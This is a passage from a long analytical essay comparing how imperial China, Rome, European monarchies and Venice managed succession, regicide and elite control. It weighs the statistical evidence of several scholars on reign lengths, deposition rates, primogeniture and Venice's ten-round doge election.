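Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, gives the examinations a larger role in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). In his account, they brought stability by occupying ambitious men for years, teaching them all the same deferential doctrine and leaving few careers outside the state. This uniformity also discouraged new ideas, so China's technology stagnated as its politics became more stable.

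Huang's main statistical evidence is that emperors reigned longer after the examinations began. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* reports that he compared six periods up to the Sui, in which reigns averaged 16 years, with seven later periods, in which they averaged 25. The difference was just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043).

That result rests on only 13 observations. The 14-year reign of Wang Mang, the usurper who interrupted the Han, is one observation, as are the 267 years of Qing rule in China. The centuries of division between the Han and the Sui, with about 90 rulers in Wang's data, are also a single observation. Long reigns at the end of the series strongly affect the result. The Kangxi and Qianlong emperors each ruled for about 60 years, in Kangxi's case partly because he came to the throne at six.

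Huang's average reign of 28 years for the Yuan also looks wrong, because the dynasty lasted 97 years and had about ten emperors. If the test used that figure, replacing it with the 8.9 years in Wang's data would lower the later average from 25 years to about 22.

The claim about stagnation has a different problem. Chinese inventors developed movable type and sailors began to use the magnetic compass under the Song, the same dynasty that expanded the examinations. Europe also innovated under stable rule, with reigns in later centuries about as long as China's. Unification may instead explain any slowdown. In two chapters described in the Centre for Quantitative History's *Data to Dynasties* (2025), Zhiwu Chen, Senhao Hu and Zhan Lin argue that it reduced the demand for military technology because a united China had fewer rival states at war.

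### Regicide in China and Europe

In Chen and Lin's full sample, rulers faced a 2.9% risk each year of being killed or forced to commit suicide. Since 35.7% of rulers died unnaturally, this implies an average reign of about 12 years. European monarchs between 600 and 1800 were murdered at a rate of roughly 1% a year, but that figure covers only murder, while the Chinese one includes rulers killed by invaders.

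An emperor's risk of violent death depended heavily on the succession. It was lower for emperors who named a successor and higher for those who came to the throne under a regency of ministers. The risk also rose if the previous emperor had died violently, and with war, drought, flood and the number of competing states. Chen and Lin credit institutional reforms under the Tang and later dynasties with changing the calculations of people at court.

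They found that China's regicide rate was generally higher and more volatile than Europe's, though lower than the Islamic world's. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* reproduces a chart from their chapter that compares Europe with 341 "mainstream" Chinese emperors after 221 BCE, leaving out the minor rulers of divided periods. The two rates converge after about 700 and then fall together, almost to zero by 1800. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, who compiled the European figures, told the University of Cambridge that murder became a very uncommon way to transfer power in Europe after the sixteenth century.

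This parallel poses a problem for both Huang's and Wang's arguments. European kings became safer without Chinese-style examinations, often while their governments were collecting more tax. The examinations may still have protected Chinese emperors, but a ruler did not have to accept a weak state to be safe from assassination.

A second chart from Chen and Lin's chapter shows no long-run trend in the length of Chinese emperors' reigns. The 100-year average rises to about 27 years during the Song dynasty and drops to about five around the Mongol conquest. European reigns, by contrast, grew longer over time.

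### Why the datasets disagree

| | Huang | Wang | Chen and Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 13 dynasties or periods | 249 rulers | 341 mainstream emperors |
| Periods of division | One observation each | Individual rulers | Minor rulers in a separate group |
| Main measure | Length of reign | Deposition by elites | Violent death |
| Finding | Longer reigns after the Sui | Fewer depositions after the Tang | Fewer killings, no trend in reigns |

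Much of the disagreement over reigns comes from how scholars treat divided periods. Across all 249 rulers in Wang's data, the average reign lasted about 12 years up to the end of the Sui and 17 years afterwards, which seems to support Huang. But if the periods of division before the Sui and after the Tang are excluded, the averages are about 15.5 and 18 years. Roughly half of the increase therefore reflects a decline in the number of small, short-lived courts. Chen and Lin leave most of those courts out of their comparison, which helps explain why they find no trend.

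The three measures can also change independently. A deposed emperor might live on in confinement, and an invader might kill an emperor whose own court was loyal. The length of a reign depends on the emperor's health and his age at accession as well as on politics. There could therefore be fewer depositions without longer reigns.

Wang's comparison with Europe is less secure. The website's version of his chart shows the Chinese deposition rate falling from 55% around the year 1000 to 20% around 1800, while Europe's falls only from 46% to 30%. But no period in the website's table has a Chinese rate above 40%, so the chart and the table probably use different samples or definitions. Wang also found in 2018 that Chinese monarchs reigned longer than European ones, but in later work he describes their reigns as about equal in length.

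The best-supported conclusion is that mainstream Chinese emperors became less likely to be killed or deposed after the Tang. It is much less certain that their reigns became longer or that the examinations were the main cause.

### A cheap state in a dangerous century

By the start of the nineteenth century, England collected 15–20% of its economic output in tax and China about 1%. Chinese farmers paid more than that, because magistrates and clerks charged unofficial fees to cover their costs, but those fees didn't fund national spending such as a navy. For a long time the Qing had little need for higher revenue. In the 1750s they destroyed the Dzungars, their last major rival on the steppe, and they ruled more territory than any earlier Chinese dynasty except the Mongol Yuan.

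In the First Opium War (1839–42), a British force of at most about 20,000 men defeated China, which had some 800,000 soldiers on paper. Many of those soldiers were scattered in small garrisons, which suited policing the population and kept any general from having a large army near the capital.

The Taiping Rebellion then forced the court to abandon some of its precautions. The regular armies could not stop the rebels, so from 1852 the court let Zeng Guofan, a senior official on mourning leave, raise troops in his home province of Hunan. His officers recruited men they knew personally and paid them largely from provincial funds, including a new tax on goods in transit. The avoidance rule had long prevented this sort of local military power. After Zeng's forces captured the rebel capital in 1864, he disbanded most of his army and stayed loyal to the throne. Fear of a divided elite doesn't explain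 that decision well, since Zeng had a large network of allies with troops of their own. Huang's emphasis on what the examinations taught fits it better, although Zeng is only one case.

Wang concludes that the empire fell because its emperors had crippled the state by fragmenting the elite. This helps explain why the Qing were vulnerable, but not why they fell when they did, in 1912, since they had governed with low taxes for more than two centuries. Official revenue roughly doubled between the 1840s and the 1890s, though provincial governors controlled much of the increase. Other scholars give more weight to population growth and a surplus of frustrated candidates for office.

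The court's last reforms also made the elite less dependent on it. When it abolished the examinations in 1905, gentry families lost their main reason to seek its approval, and from 1909 elected provincial assemblies gave them a place to organize against it. Soldiers at Wuchang mutinied in October 1911, and within two months most provinces had declared independence, many with the support of their assemblies.

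## Passing on supreme power: Rome's unsolved succession

Succession, the transfer of supreme power from one holder to the next, affects how people behave long before a ruler dies. In China, an emperor's risk of a violent death depended heavily on whether people knew who would succeed him.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, distinguish two problems. The first, which they call the coordination problem, arises when there is no known heir. Nobles and officers can't be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after the ruler's death, so they prepare for a fight over the throne, and some may start it early. Naming an heir solves this problem but creates a rival, because the heir gains more than anyone from the ruler's death and can build a following while he waits. The political scientist John Herz named this the "crown-prince problem" in 1952. The economist Gordon Tullock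 argued in 1987 that primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, eases both problems because everyone knows who is next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

China's Qing dynasty had another kind of succession rule that Rome also lacked. From 1723, the emperor sealed the written name of his heir in a box in the palace, and officials opened it after he died. The court knew that there was an heir, but because the name was secret, no prince could recruit supporters as the heir.

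### A monarchy disguised as a republic

By tradition, the Roman Republic began with the expulsion of a hated king, and senators murdered Julius Caesar in 44 BCE partly because he seemed to want a crown. Augustus therefore avoided the title. He held power through offices and commands that the Senate and people had voted to him personally. A Roman could leave his son a name and a fortune but not a public office. Goldsworthy (2009) writes in *The Fall of the West* that because Augustus was not formally a king, there was "no clear institution to arrange the succession". Creating one by law would have meant admitting that the republic was over.

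Augustus got around the problem of succession by sharing his powers with an heir while he was still alive. After several younger candidates had died, he adopted his stepson Tiberius in 4 CE. When Augustus died ten years later, Tiberius already held powers close to the emperor's, and the Senate had little left to decide.

Adoption made a man a son in Roman law, so an emperor could choose his heir and still draw on the soldiers' loyalty to a ruling family. Between 98 and 161, each new emperor was the adopted son of his predecessor. None of the four emperors who made these adoptions had a living son, although later admirers saw the practice as a principle of choosing the best man. Marcus Aurelius did have a son, Commodus, who succeeded him in 180 with disastrous results.

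When family arrangements failed, soldiers chose the emperor. The Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, was the largest body of troops in Rome. In 41 CE some of its officers murdered the emperor Caligula. While senators debated whether to restore the republic, the Guard proclaimed Caligula's uncle Claudius emperor, and he paid each man about five years' wages. The frontier legions had far more men, but they did not make an emperor until a generation later.

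### 69, 193 and the third-century crisis

Nero killed himself in June 68, leaving no heir, after Galba, the governor of a Spanish province, rebelled against him. The historian Tacitus wrote that this revealed a secret of the empire, that an emperor could be made outside Rome. Galba was about 70 and childless, and in January 69 the legions on the Rhine proclaimed their commander, Vitellius, emperor. Galba tried to strengthen his position by adopting a young nobleman as his heir. This enraged Otho, an ally who had expected to be chosen, and within five days he persuaded the Praetorians to kill both Galba and the heir. Vitellius defeated Otho in April, and in December troops loyal to Vespasian, the commander in Judaea, killed Vitellius. Vespasian had two grown sons, who succeeded him in turn.

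The next breakdown came after conspirators murdered Commodus on the last day of 192. The Praetorians killed his successor, Pertinax, within three months and then took bids for the throne from two senators. Armies in Britain, Syria and on the Danube each backed their own general. The Danube commander, Septimius Severus, won, but not until 197. He replaced the Guard with men from his own legions. Although he had won the throne in battle, he evidently thought a family claim was worth having, and in 195 he announced that he was the son of Marcus Aurelius, who had been dead for 15 years.

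In 235, soldiers on the Rhine killed the last emperor of Severus's dynasty and proclaimed Maximinus, an officer who had never sat in the Senate. *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire* (Oxford University Press) counts more than 80 men who claimed the throne over the next 49 years, all but four of whom died violently at Roman hands. The count includes men who held a single province for a few months. In 260 the Persians captured the emperor Valerian. Gaul had its own emperors for over a decade, while the rulers of Palmyra, a city in the Syrian desert, came to control much of the east.

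Goldsworthy argues that the missing law of succession cannot explain all this by itself, because Rome had no such law in the first two centuries either, and there were only two serious civil wars between Augustus's victory and the death of Severus's last rival. Revolts by governors against Claudius, Domitian and Marcus Aurelius collapsed quickly. In his view the pool of possible emperors changed. At first only a few distinguished senators could hope to rule, and the emperor knew them all personally. By the late third century senators had almost stopped commanding troops, and any officer who could win over some soldiers was a potential rival.

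Goldsworthy thinks Rome's two centuries of internal peace lasted too long to be luck. Luck probably helped, though, since a run of emperors had no sons, which postponed any contest between an adopted heir and a natural one. Civil war was possible throughout because Rome had no rule of succession, and it became frequent once far more men could compete for the throne.

### Diocletian's four emperors

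Diocletian, a general whose troops proclaimed him emperor in 284, tried to fix both the shortage of trusted commanders and the succession. In 286 he made a fellow officer, Maximian, joint senior emperor, or Augustus. In 293 each Augustus took a junior colleague, titled Caesar. Modern historians call this the tetrarchy, or rule of four. There was now an emperor near most frontiers, and each Augustus had an experienced heir.

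Diocletian and Maximian abdicated on the same day in 305, and their Caesars became Augusti. Two officers were made the new Caesars, although Maximian and one of the new Augusti, Constantius, had adult sons. Diocletian had only a daughter. Constantius died at York the next year, and his soldiers proclaimed his son Constantine. Maximian's son Maxentius then seized Rome with the help of the Praetorians. Constantine had eliminated all his rivals by 324. But when he died in 337, soldiers killed most of his male relatives to clear the way for his three sons, two of whom were soon at war with each other.

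In Tullock's terms, the tetrarchy solved the coordination problem but made the crown-prince problem about as bad as possible. The heirs were grown men with armies, and they had been chosen over others with equally good armies and a better family claim. The system seems to have depended on Diocletian's personal authority, and Goldsworthy notes that nobody else could match it for long. He adds that having several emperors let an ambitious man rise to supreme power in stages.

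The reforms reduced the number of challengers. Omissi (2018), in *Emperors and Usurpers in the Later Roman Empire*, counts at least 37 men who claimed imperial power between 284 and 395, or about one every three years, compared with more than one a year during the crisis. But the wars grew larger. The armies of the whole east fought those of the whole west five times in the fourth century. The chronicler Zonaras gives 54,000 dead for the battle of Mursa in 351, though he wrote almost eight centuries later.

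### Did civil war wear the empire down?

Goldsworthy argues that battle losses were only part of the damage from Rome's civil wars. An emperor normally abandoned a foreign campaign to fight a Roman rival, so the frontiers lost their garrisons. To protect themselves, emperors split provinces into smaller units and separated military from civil command. This made it harder to organize a revolt, but also to raise an army against invaders. An emperor who trusted nobody with a large force had to lead every major campaign himself, and regions he neglected were likely to proclaim their own emperor. Philip Matyszak, reviewing Goldsworthy's book, describes the result as a breakdown of trust, in which a successful general had to try for the throne almost in self-defence.

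One objection to blaming these succession struggles for Rome's fall is that the empire survived more than two centuries of them. *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire* finds that 27 of the 29 decades between 190 and 480 had a Roman civil war. History News Network's *Why Did Rome Fall?* argues that the empire's internal weaknesses were old and had never brought it down by themselves. The survival of the eastern half fits this view, as do field surveys of broken pottery, which show that farming in most regions peaked in the fourth century, after the worst of the civil wars. Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of *How Rome Fell* (2010) similarly says that civil war "doesn't seem satisfying as an explanation in itself".

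Goldsworthy argues that Rome was so much larger and richer than its neighbours that it could be badly run for a long time, since no enemy could have overthrown it in the third or fourth century. This is plausible but hard to test, because decay is then compatible with both survival and collapse. The comparison with the east is more useful, and it supports his argument more than his critics allow. No usurper took Constantinople between 395 and 475, whereas the west had nine emperors in its last 21 years. Some of that turnover resulted from lost revenue rather than causing it. Civil war was clearly not enough to destroy the empire, but it left fewer soldiers and less money to deal with invaders.

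### How long emperors lasted

Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, wrote a paper that treated Roman emperors as components that might fail (Georgia Tech, 2020). Of the 69 who ruled from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, 43 (62%) died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle. *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*, in Live Science, reports that he compared their risk to playing Russian roulette with four bullets instead of one. The list leaves out most failed usurpers, so the odds were worse for all those who claimed the throne, taken together.

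Saleh found that the risk of a violent death was high at first, fell for about a decade, rose to a second peak around the fifteenth year and then fell again. Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, reanalysed his data. They objected that Saleh's curve eventually drops to zero, as if every emperor would be killed if he only reigned long enough. Their model adds a group who would never die violently, which they estimate at about 25%. For everyone else, the chance of surviving t years is

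S(t) = (t/0.5)^−0.382

from six months up to year 13, after which it falls much more steeply. The table gives the share of emperors who would have escaped a violent death by each point if none had died naturally first.

| Years in office | Saleh | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 83% |
| 5 | 63% | 56% |
| 13 | 42% | 46% |
| 20 | 24% | 26% |
| 40 | 12% | 25% |

In the second model, an emperor's risk is about 17% in his first year and under 2% in his eleventh, then jumps to about 20% in his fourteenth. The early danger makes sense, since a new emperor had not yet shown that he could pay his troops or defeat a rival. The late jump is less secure because it depends on a few emperors who reigned for 13 to 15 years, including Nero, Domitian and Gallienus, and because Ramos and colleagues chose the turning point that best fitted the data. The two models differ most at 40 years, a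 length of reign only Augustus reached.

Emperors who inherited the throne lasted significantly longer before a violent death than those who gained it in other ways, while province of birth made no difference. This fits the idea that a family claim deterred challengers. But men tended to seize power in bad times, when any emperor would have been in danger.

Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007) found in *Brittle power* that the lengths of Roman reigns fitted an exponential distribution, which means that the risk of a reign ending stayed constant over time. This seems to contradict Saleh, but they counted reigns that ended from any cause. The total risk could stay roughly level if the risk of murder fell with time in office while the risk of natural death rose with age.

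*Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by the same team of Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, reports a similar result for China. According to the paper, emperors' reigns between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years, whatever the emperor's age at accession. A reign therefore had about a 7% chance of ending each year and lasted about 14 years on average. At that rate, one reign in 64 would last more than 60 years, or four or five among the 282 emperors Wang counted. Two did, a difference well within the range of chance.

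### Primogeniture in Europe

European monarchies allow a better test of succession rules than Rome or China because their rules varied. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800 and compared primogeniture with two other rules. In elective monarchies, nobles chose a king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in early Slavic states, the throne went to the ruler's brothers in order of age before it passed to the next generation.

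| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age at accession | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor, years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

A monarch counted as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Kokkonen and Sundell used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor changes the hazard of deposition, meaning the risk at a given time, without assuming how that hazard changes over time. Monarchs under primogeniture had a 75% lower hazard than elected ones when the model adjusted only for the date of accession. The difference was 63% when it also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

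Seniority did worse than election, although it always supplied an heir. Kokkonen and Sundell infer that a rival heir was more dangerous than no heir, since an ambitious brother close to the king's age might never reign if he waited. They also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That comparison is weak evidence, because a successful rebel usually kept the king's son from succeeding.

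Relatives could also help a monarch. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies and found that monarchs with more relatives were less likely to be deposed. Female relatives reduced the threat from both family members and outsiders, while male relatives mainly reduced the threat from outsiders, which fits the idea that brothers and uncles were both allies and rivals.

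### Did primogeniture cause stability?

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture on their nobles. To address this possibility, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, which meant relying on the 12 states that changed their rules. Under primogeniture the hazard was still about 66% lower than under election in the same country, even after they accounted for whether the previous monarch had been overthrown. Parliaments seemed to halve the hazard in the comparison across countries but had no clear effect within countries.

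This rules out permanent differences between countries, but not the possibility that a state adopted the rule just as its monarchy was growing stronger. The dating of the rules adds a bias. A new succession law counted only if a successor took the throne under it and reigned for at least a year, and it then counted from the reign of the king who had introduced it. A king whose nobles overthrew him for trying to make his son heir would therefore not appear as a failure of primogeniture. Such cases must be few compared with 451 monarchs, but they matter more when the comparison depends on 12 states. A second version of the data, based on what families did in practice over long periods, gave broadly the same results.

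The evidence on whole states is more suggestive than conclusive. Of 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent in 1800 and only one, Mallorca, fell to conquest. The other eight disappeared through unions, mostly because one person inherited two thrones. All 11 states that used only election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. But most of those nine lay in the path of the Ottomans or the Mongols, and a different succession rule would hardly have saved Serbia or Kiev. Primogeniture could also weaken a state in war by putting a child or a fool on the throne. In the first two or three centuries after a state adopted it, foreign enemies were more likely to depose its monarchs, and the rule became an advantage only later.

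Primogeniture probably made European monarchs safer, since the effect is large and holds in comparisons within countries, but the true effect may be smaller than two-thirds. Whether it made their states last longer is much less certain.

### Why the office could outlast its holders

Haywood and colleagues conclude that a stable society neither needs a stable ruler nor guarantees one. If an order could end only at a change of ruler, its hazard rate would be

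h = r × q

where r is the number of changes of ruler per year and q is the chance that any one change destroys the order. With r at 7%, as in China, an order would last 2,132 years on average if q were about 0.7%, or one change in 148. Emperors could therefore fall often, so long as the throne seldom fell with them.

In Rome q was low because the men who overthrew emperors wanted to be emperor themselves. Goldsworthy stresses that usurpers fought for power and did not want to destroy or change the empire. A winner needed its taxes to reward his supporters, and ordinary soldiers on the losing side could usually join him. The senators who discussed restoring the republic in 41 had no army, and no later claimant seriously tried to abolish the throne.

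The office of emperor survived in Byzantium for another thousand years, still without a law of succession. The totals that Ramos and colleagues give for all 175 emperors imply that about 31% of those who ruled after 395 died violently, half the earlier share. But rivals blinded many others or forced them into monasteries.

But r and q are not independent, because each civil war used up soldiers and revenue that the next emperor needed. Eventually, too little of either remained in the west to make the office worth having. Odoacer's soldiers wanted land, which he could give them without an emperor, so he chose not to replace the one he had deposed and sent the imperial regalia to Constantinople.

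## Power without a monarch: Venice

Venice avoided the kind of wars over the throne that Rome had by making its highest office hardly worth seizing. The doge held office for life and lived in a palace, but from the late twelfth century he could do very little alone. As in any ruling group without a master, each of the nobles around him might have liked to rule alone, and nearly all stood to lose if someone else did, but no higher authority could punish a man who tried.

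*Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) argues that constitutional limits last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that powerful people have their own reasons to uphold them. A Venetian noble who helped a would-be tyrant would gain only if he joined the tyrant's inner circle. Otherwise he would lose his vote and his turn in office. Rotation gave nobles more reason to uphold the limits, since a man who let a colleague abuse an office might soon suffer under its next holder. It also gave plotters little time to build a following.

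### From ruling families to a bound doge

Early doges were much closer to monarchs than later ones. In *International Trade and Institutional Change*, Puga and Trefler (2014) show that every doge between 810 and 1032 was a close relative of another doge, and that most belonged to one of three dynasties. In 1032, after a revolt, the silk merchant Domenico Flabanico became doge. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to consult two judges.

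The second change followed a crisis that began in 1171, when the Byzantine emperor arrested thousands of Venetians living in his empire. The doge's rescue fleet failed, and a mob killed him in May 1172. Leading families then created the Great Council and gave the doge six councillors who answered to it. Each new doge had to swear a public oath that listed what he could not do, such as take state property or judge cases against himself.

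Puga and Trefler attribute both changes to the growth of trade, which made new families rich enough to demand a share of power. The number of people endorsing a doge's document rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982, and on average 59% of the legible names came from families with no earlier record. The timing fits their argument, although an unpopular doge and a lost fleet were the immediate causes.

### Councils that watched one another

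The main bodies of the mature constitution had different sizes and terms.

| Body | Members | Term | Immediate re-election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Council | About 950 in 1323, about 2,500 in the 1500s | Life | Not needed |
| Senate | About 300 in the 1500s | One year | Allowed |
| Great sages | 6 | Six months | Barred |
| Council of Ten | 10, sitting with the doge and his councillors | One year | Barred |
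| Doge | 1 | Life | Not needed |

The Great Council filled most other offices. Lots decided which members could nominate candidates, so a patron could not count on placing his friends. The Senate handled foreign policy, trade and finance, and the great sages prepared its business. The Council of Ten dealt with treason and state secrets.

Venice had no separation of powers, as Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020) point out in *Long live the doge?*. Its councils mixed legislative, executive and judicial authority, and several of them shared members, so they could obstruct one another. González de Lara (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of Constitutionalism*, argues that close oversight and the structure of offices left each official little room to use state power for himself.

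The doge was under the tightest control. After 1249, officials revised the oath of office whenever a doge died, usually to close a gap his conduct had revealed. From 1501, three inquisitors also examined each dead doge's record and could fine his heirs for his offences.

In 1355 Doge Marino Falier plotted to overthrow the nobles' government, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded. A painted black curtain still fills the place of his portrait in the Great Council's hall. By the sixteenth century the Ten had themselves become too strong, taking over much of the Senate's work in finance and diplomacy. The Great Council responded in 1582 by refusing to elect the extra members who sat with the Ten, and the Senate recovered its role.

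### Ten rounds to elect a doge

Venice began using electoral colleges to choose the doge in the 1170s. After the 40 electors tied in 1229, the Venetians added a forty-first, and in 1268 they adopted a procedure that lasted, with minor changes, until 1797.

| Round | Who chose, and how | Chosen | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 | |
| 2 | Lot, from the 30 | 9 | |
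| 3 | Vote of the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot, from the 40 | 12 | |
| 5 | Vote of the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot, from the 25 | 9 | |
| 7 | Vote of the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot, from the 45 | 11 | |
| 9 | Vote of the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote of the 41 | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Only members aged 30 or over took part, and no college could include two men from the same family. Officials also isolated the electors to guard against bribery, as Molinari (2020) describes in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*.

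In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) calculated each faction's chances if two factions competed for the office. They assumed that a faction with enough votes in a college would fill the next college with its own men, and that otherwise the two would divide the places in proportion. For factions of at least 43 men, the result then depends largely on how many of the nine men chosen in round 2 belong to each faction. A faction with two or fewer of the nine cannot win. With three it has a 20% chance, with four 39%, with five 61% and with six 80%, and with seven or more it is certain to win.

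By this formula, a minority faction with 20% of a large electorate would win about 7% of elections, and one with 40% would win about a third. The high voting thresholds also protected minorities, because the factions had to bargain if neither had seven of the nine. In an electorate of 480, the size of the Great Council in 1268, they would more likely than not have to bargain once the smaller faction had 138 supporters.

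Mowbray and Gollmann also asked which size of faction would be most attractive if a doge divided a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority voting, the best size is just over half the electorate, since extra members only reduce each supporter's share. Under the Venetian rules, it is about three-quarters, so those rules favour broad coalitions.

The Venetian rules had a mixed effect on bribery. A man who buys just over half the votes is certain to win under majority voting, but under the Venetian rules he has only about an even chance if everyone else opposes him, and he needs about 77% of the voters for a 90% chance. The rules also made a small chance easier to buy, because 20% of the votes gives a candidate some chance of winning, while in a two-way majority contest it gives him none. The procedure made sense for nobles who feared a guaranteed takeover more than an occasional lucky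 candidate.

Venice's system for electing its doge also had practical weaknesses. From 1328 a boy drew the lots, and the official who selected him took the first boy he saw after praying at St Mark's. A faction could have trained a boy and placed him where the official would see him first. In 1423 Francesco Foscari's supporters allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to tempt others into backing Foscari, and then switched their own votes to him. His total rose from 17 votes to 26 in a single ballot.

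Coggins and Perali (1998) argue in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* that the final voting threshold contributed to Venice's stability. The threshold agrees with a modern formula for avoiding voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The match must be partly luck, since nobody knew the formula in 1268.

### Old men and short reigns

Only two of the 75 doges elected after 1268 came from their predecessor's family, compared with seven of the 43 before. But Mowbray and Gollmann note that such successions had already stopped in the eleventh century, after Venice banned doges from naming a co-ruler. The ten-round election therefore did not end dynasties, though it may have kept them from returning. It also did not spread the office widely, since 70 of the 75 doges came from families that already had seats on the Great Council in 1297.

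Electors also limited a doge's time in office by choosing old men. Smith and colleagues call this an informal term limit that no doge could repeal. *It's a Doge's Life* (Merelo-Guervós, 2023) reports their count, in which doges served an average of 13.2 years before 1172 and 7.6 years afterwards. Merelo-Guervós tested a separate dataset and dated the change to 1329, just after the closure of the Great Council, with no significant shift around 1172. Foscari was elected younger, at about 50, and held office for 34 years before the Ten forced him out.

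Venice replaced its doge about every seven years between 1268 and 1797, twice as often as China replaced its emperor, but no vacancy in the dogeship led to a civil war.

Elaborate voting rules were not enough by themselves. Genoa, Venice's great rival, also adopted a complicated mix of lots and votes in 1528. Molinari's *Much ado about nothing* simulated this system using the actual membership of the Genoese nobility and concluded that it was too biased to bring peace among the nobles.

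### How the Great Council closed

Before the closure, a poor Venetian could enter long-distance trade through a *colleganza*, a partnership for a single voyage. In the usual form, an investor supplied the capital, took three-quarters of the profit and bore any loss, while the travelling merchant took the other quarter. Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, sailed to Constantinople under such a contract in 1199. By 1207 he was a councillor to the Venetian governor there and was financing other merchants.

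Men like Stagnario threatened the established families. Puga and Trefler compiled 8,178 names from the Great Council's lists for 1261–96. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Even the powerful Falier family fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

After four failed attempts, the old families won a decisive vote in February 1297. Anyone who had sat on the Great Council in the previous four years could now keep his seat with the support of 12 members of the Council of Forty, which the old families controlled. Outsiders faced much greater obstacles. Later laws ended the election of new members and, in 1323, limited seats to men whose fathers and grandfathers had held them.

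Yet the council more than doubled, from an average of 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in 1293–96. Some historians therefore see the closure mainly as an enlargement, or as a legal description of what was already happening.

Puga and Trefler explain both the enlargement and the closure with a model of revolt. Let H be the share of the population rich enough to sit in the council, M the share of middling merchants who hope to join them, and k the fighting strength of a council member relative to an outsider. Closing the council harms only the middling merchants, so the members can do it safely once

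kH > M

Restricting trade harms every commoner. If N is the nobles' share of the population, they can do that safely only once

kN > 1 − N

If k is 9 and 60% of people are poor, the rich can close the council once they make up just over 4% of the population, but they need just over 10% to restrict trade. They must therefore admit some of their most dangerous competitors before they can do so. This matches the order of events, but nobody can measure k, and Puga and Trefler designed the model to explain this case.

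Venice imposed the restrictions on trade in the 1320s. The state took over the galley convoys, which carried the most valuable goods, and let only nobles bid for the right to operate them. A law of 1324 also forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler looked for the effect in 381 surviving *colleganza* contracts. They counted people as commoners if their families had no seat in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323.

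| Period | Contracts | Share involving a commoner |
|---|---|---|
| 1073–1200 | 65 | 42% |
| 1201–1240 | 142 | 46% |
| 1241–1261 | 59 | 51% |
| 1310–1323 | 81 | 27% |
| 1324–1342 | 34 | 3% |

The last drop is less certain than it looks, because one notary, the priest Felice de Merlis, seems to have drawn up all 34 of the latest contracts. Seven of his 44 earlier contracts involved commoners, compared with one of these 34. Chance alone would produce a fall that large about 6% of the time. The ban on commoners bidding for galleys is better evidence of exclusion, though they could still trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

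### Stability, stagnation and the myth of Venice

At first the closure made Venice less stable. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven companions forced their way into the council chamber, and the government hanged them. An armed rising in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. The nobles created the Council of Ten a few weeks later to hunt down the survivors. Puga and Trefler call 1300 to 1355 the most violent period within Venice between 976 and 1797. They blame the closure, but the historian Gerhard Rösch thinks the rebels had personal motives.

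After Falier's execution, the nobles kept control for more than four centuries. Hereditary seats helped, because a family that lost its money still had a seat to lose by rebelling. Many nobles, perhaps most, became poor after the plague of 1348 and the wars with Genoa, and they used their votes to get salaried posts. A law of 1367, which passed only at the fifth attempt, gave the Great Council the power to approve candidates for government jobs. Later laws reserved particular jobs for poor nobles.

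The same arrangement entrenched the elite. The share of families leaving the council each year fell from 1.2% before the closure to 0.14% afterwards. Puga and Trefler also traced 6,959 noble marriages between 1400 and 1599 and found that the best-connected families of the fifteenth century were still the best connected in the sixteenth. None of the families first admitted during the enlargement had joined them. Around 1500, twelve families held half the shares in the galley trade, and some operators colluded to fix prices.

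The case for economic stagnation is much weaker. In the two centuries after the closure, Venice conquered a large part of northern Italy and acquired Cyprus. By the mid-1500s it was also a leading producer of woollen cloth and printed books. Puga and Trefler plausibly argue that monopoly in the galley trade pushed people out of seafaring and into industry, but Venice grew richer during that shift, and its decline came long after the closure had limited who could profit.

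Admirers of Venice attributed its stability to patricians who selflessly served the public, a tradition that the New York Review of Books describes as dominant from the seventeenth century. Historians call this the "myth of Venice", and James Grubb examined its many forms in a 1986 article. In research from the same year, Donald Queller found that nobles corruptly used the Great Council for their own advantage. This corruption undermines the myth but not the argument for the constitution, because the constitution was supposed to work even with selfish men.

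### The lagoon, the neighbours and the constitution

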